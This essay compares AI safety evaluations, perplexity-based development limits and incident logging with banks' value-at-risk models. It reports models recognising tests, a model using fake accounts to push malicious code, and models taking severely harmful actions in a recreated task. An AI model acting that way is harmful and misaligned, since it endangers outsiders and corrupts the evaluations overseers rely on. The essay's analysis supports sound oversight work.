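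Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models did better because they were better trained or because they recognised the test. Anthropic has some evidence for better training. When it added more training exercises aimed at alignment, biased reasoning fell on a test it had kept out of the training. But a model could have recognised that test too. Both explanations are probably partly right, and a customer who sees only the improved score cannot tell how much of the improvement will carry over to real work.

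Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted that more capable models would be more aware of evaluation and training, and that the main current methods of checking their alignment would work less well (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

### Changes to the tests

AI testers sometimes change their methods, as JPMorgan did in 2012, and they can have good reasons. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. This was standard in the institute's cybersecurity tests at the time but no longer is. The change was sensible, because a test should not harm outsiders. But a later model tested without a connection cannot attack anyone on the internet, so finding no such incidents in 43 runs would be very little evidence that it is safer than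 Mythos 5.

Anthropic handled a change of tests better by running old and new models on the same exercise and publishing the results together. In a recreated task with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time. The change of tests cannot explain that difference. In April 2012, by contrast, JPMorgan's investors could compare the bank's new VaR figure only with earlier figures from a different model.

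The comparison may still favour the newer models. Anthropic designed the exercise after learning how Mythos 5 had failed, so that model was likely to do badly on it. Anthropic also said that uncertainty about the set-up made it hard to know how concerning the 30% was.

Scores with the same name can come from different calculations. Anthropic made its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, using data on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The reference page *Epoch AI* warns that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. Directly comparing an internal score of 149 with a public score of 174 would be a mistake much like comparing J.P. Morgan's 95% VaR with Chase's 99% VaR.

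Companies have also changed the limits themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped their promises to pause development. This is more like Lehman raising its risk limit than JPMorgan replacing its model, because a company that relaxes a promise doesn't need to improve its test results.

None of these examples involves a developer softening a test to get a model under a limit. The best evidence of motive at JPMorgan came from internal e-mails, and investigators would probably need similar documents to establish motive at an AI company.

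### Perplexity as a limit on AI development

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a ceiling on AI development tied to a measurement, which is closer to a bank's VaR limit. Pachocki made the technical case on 22 November. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

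The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Models read text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

perplexity = e^loss

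A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Developers measure it after pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text, and before the later stages that teach it to solve problems and act as an assistant.

OpenAI has tracked the measure privately since at least 2019 and, from GPT-3.5 on, has tested it on internal code that it keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last two columns below follow from them, if OpenAI uses natural logarithms:

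| Point on the scale | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI methods draw on intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. He thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in prediction, so a limit on that progress would apply no matter how much of the research AI systems do themselves. Developers would agree not to cross a first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by finding a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

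Perplexity has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. At least in pretraining, it also captures improvements in efficiency that a limit on computing power would miss. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called it a natural metric to track and set limits around (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026).

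Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. His comparison of three OpenAI models makes the point:

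| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's internal capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same | 149 |

According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. In that time, the models learned to reason through problems at length. Someone who followed only the loss would have thought that progress had almost stopped. Similarly, the VaR figure from JPMorgan's new model hardly changed when the net notional of its credit portfolio tripled.

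Kaplan's more serious objection is that a limit that held back pretraining would give developers a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he warned "may be a more dangerous path". They could also use the wait to find better ways to train. A trader with a VaR limit has a similar reason to sell disaster insurance.

The figures are also hard to compare between companies, because each company tests on its own code and divides text into tokens in its own way. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 91. A developer that splits the passage into 100 tokens would report a loss of 0.91 per token, the same as GPT-4's, while one that splits it into 130 would report 0.70, inside the range where Pachocki expects transformative abilities. Dividing by characters instead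 of tokens would remove this difference, but the companies would still be testing on different code. A company near the limit could raise its reported loss by testing on code that is harder to predict, without changing the model.

OpenAI's own series may have a related fault. Its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens, an equally good model would have a loss per token about 5% higher, so part of the apparent standstill could be an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord was concerned that the shape of the whole graph might be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubted this, but OpenAI has admitted that the test data are limited. Mowshowitz also thought that following each company's own trend was more important at first than comparing companies.

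Pachocki suggested limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so some of this criticism applies more to a simplified version of his proposal than to the proposal itself. Kaplan's evidence is also weakened by its reliance on an index that Anthropic maintains and outsiders cannot fully check. But the objection about reinforcement learning is still convincing, because the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large even though their losses are almost the same. A limit would need at least one other measure that covers the finished model.

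It would also need someone to check the figures. The Rupture Brief pointed out that neither OpenAI essay names an outside verifier. Kaplan, by contrast, discussed placing independent evaluators inside the companies. Supervisors had to approve banks' VaR models before the banks could use them to set capital, and many of those models were still poor.

### No daily losses and no common unit

A director can judge a VaR of $16.5 million by comparing it with the bank's capital, but has no similar way to interpret an AI model's loss of 0.70. Pachocki wrote that he did not know which abilities would appear in the range he was worried about, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted where past abilities would fall on the scale. A company would therefore have to choose its limit without knowing which abilities models past that limit would have.

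Bank staff can also test a VaR figure against 250 trading results a year. The closest AI equivalent to this record is a list of incidents. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in its Frontier Risk Report, and wants companies to log them systematically and investigate the worst in depth.

Even with a complete log of incidents, nobody could backtest a grade of C+ or an audit score of 1.4, because neither predicts a number of incidents. A developer would have to publish a forecast, such as one serious unauthorised action per million agent runs. It should then expect about ten in 10 million runs, and 25 would almost certainly mean the forecast was too low. Developers run agents often enough to do this test.

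They would also have to find the incidents. A bank learns its profit or loss every evening whether or not anyone suspects a problem, but an AI company may have to search for failures. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the set that contained the fourth incident. An increase in reported incidents may therefore mean that models are behaving worse or that companies are looking harder. Outside investigators also depend on what a company lets them examine. Fortune reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study only the events of 7 to 13 July. METR's agreement with Anthropic allows METR to look beyond the dates of the incidents.

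AI companies also look less vulnerable to the banks' mistake because their safety frameworks generally don't set one limit on total danger, whereas VaR adds different kinds of risk together. According to a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons. A model with an excellent average score can still reach one of these thresholds.

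Separate thresholds also have measurement problems. One method is to have novices attempt a simulation of part of the dangerous task, give only some of them the model, and compare the two groups' success rates. Suppose 10% of 40 people succeed without the model and 25% of another 40 succeed with it. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 8, so chance could plausibly explain it. A cautious company could treat the threshold as reached, but one that wants to release the model could call the result inconclusive.

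Some developers also publish separate measures instead of a single index. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research is done by AI systems, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures have no common unit, and Anthropic did not combine them. A reader can therefore see whether automation is rising while oversight is getting worse, which an average could hide.

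### What AI companies' boards receive

OpenAI announced in September 2024 that company leaders would brief the board's Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and that the committee could delay a release. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement whether the committee would see averages, the worst transcripts, or a one-word risk rating, or whether anyone would tell it when a test had changed.

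Lehman's board papers became public because a bankruptcy court appointed an examiner, and JPMorgan's e-mails became public because a Senate subcommittee investigated the bank. The inquiries into the AI incidents of 2026 have focused on what the agents did and why. There appears to be no comparable public account of what an AI company's directors knew beforehand, so it is impossible to tell whether a reassuring score influenced them.

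Readers outside a company can miss much of the detail behind a risk assessment. For example, in autumn 2026 METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. METR did tell readers what kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

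The reason METR had to leave out evidence is legitimate, as JPMorgan's was when it kept the details of its positions from other traders. It does not apply to a company's own directors, who could ask for that evidence. But directors can only ask about what they know exists, and Lehman's directors had apparently never heard of the single-transaction limit when the firm stopped enforcing it.
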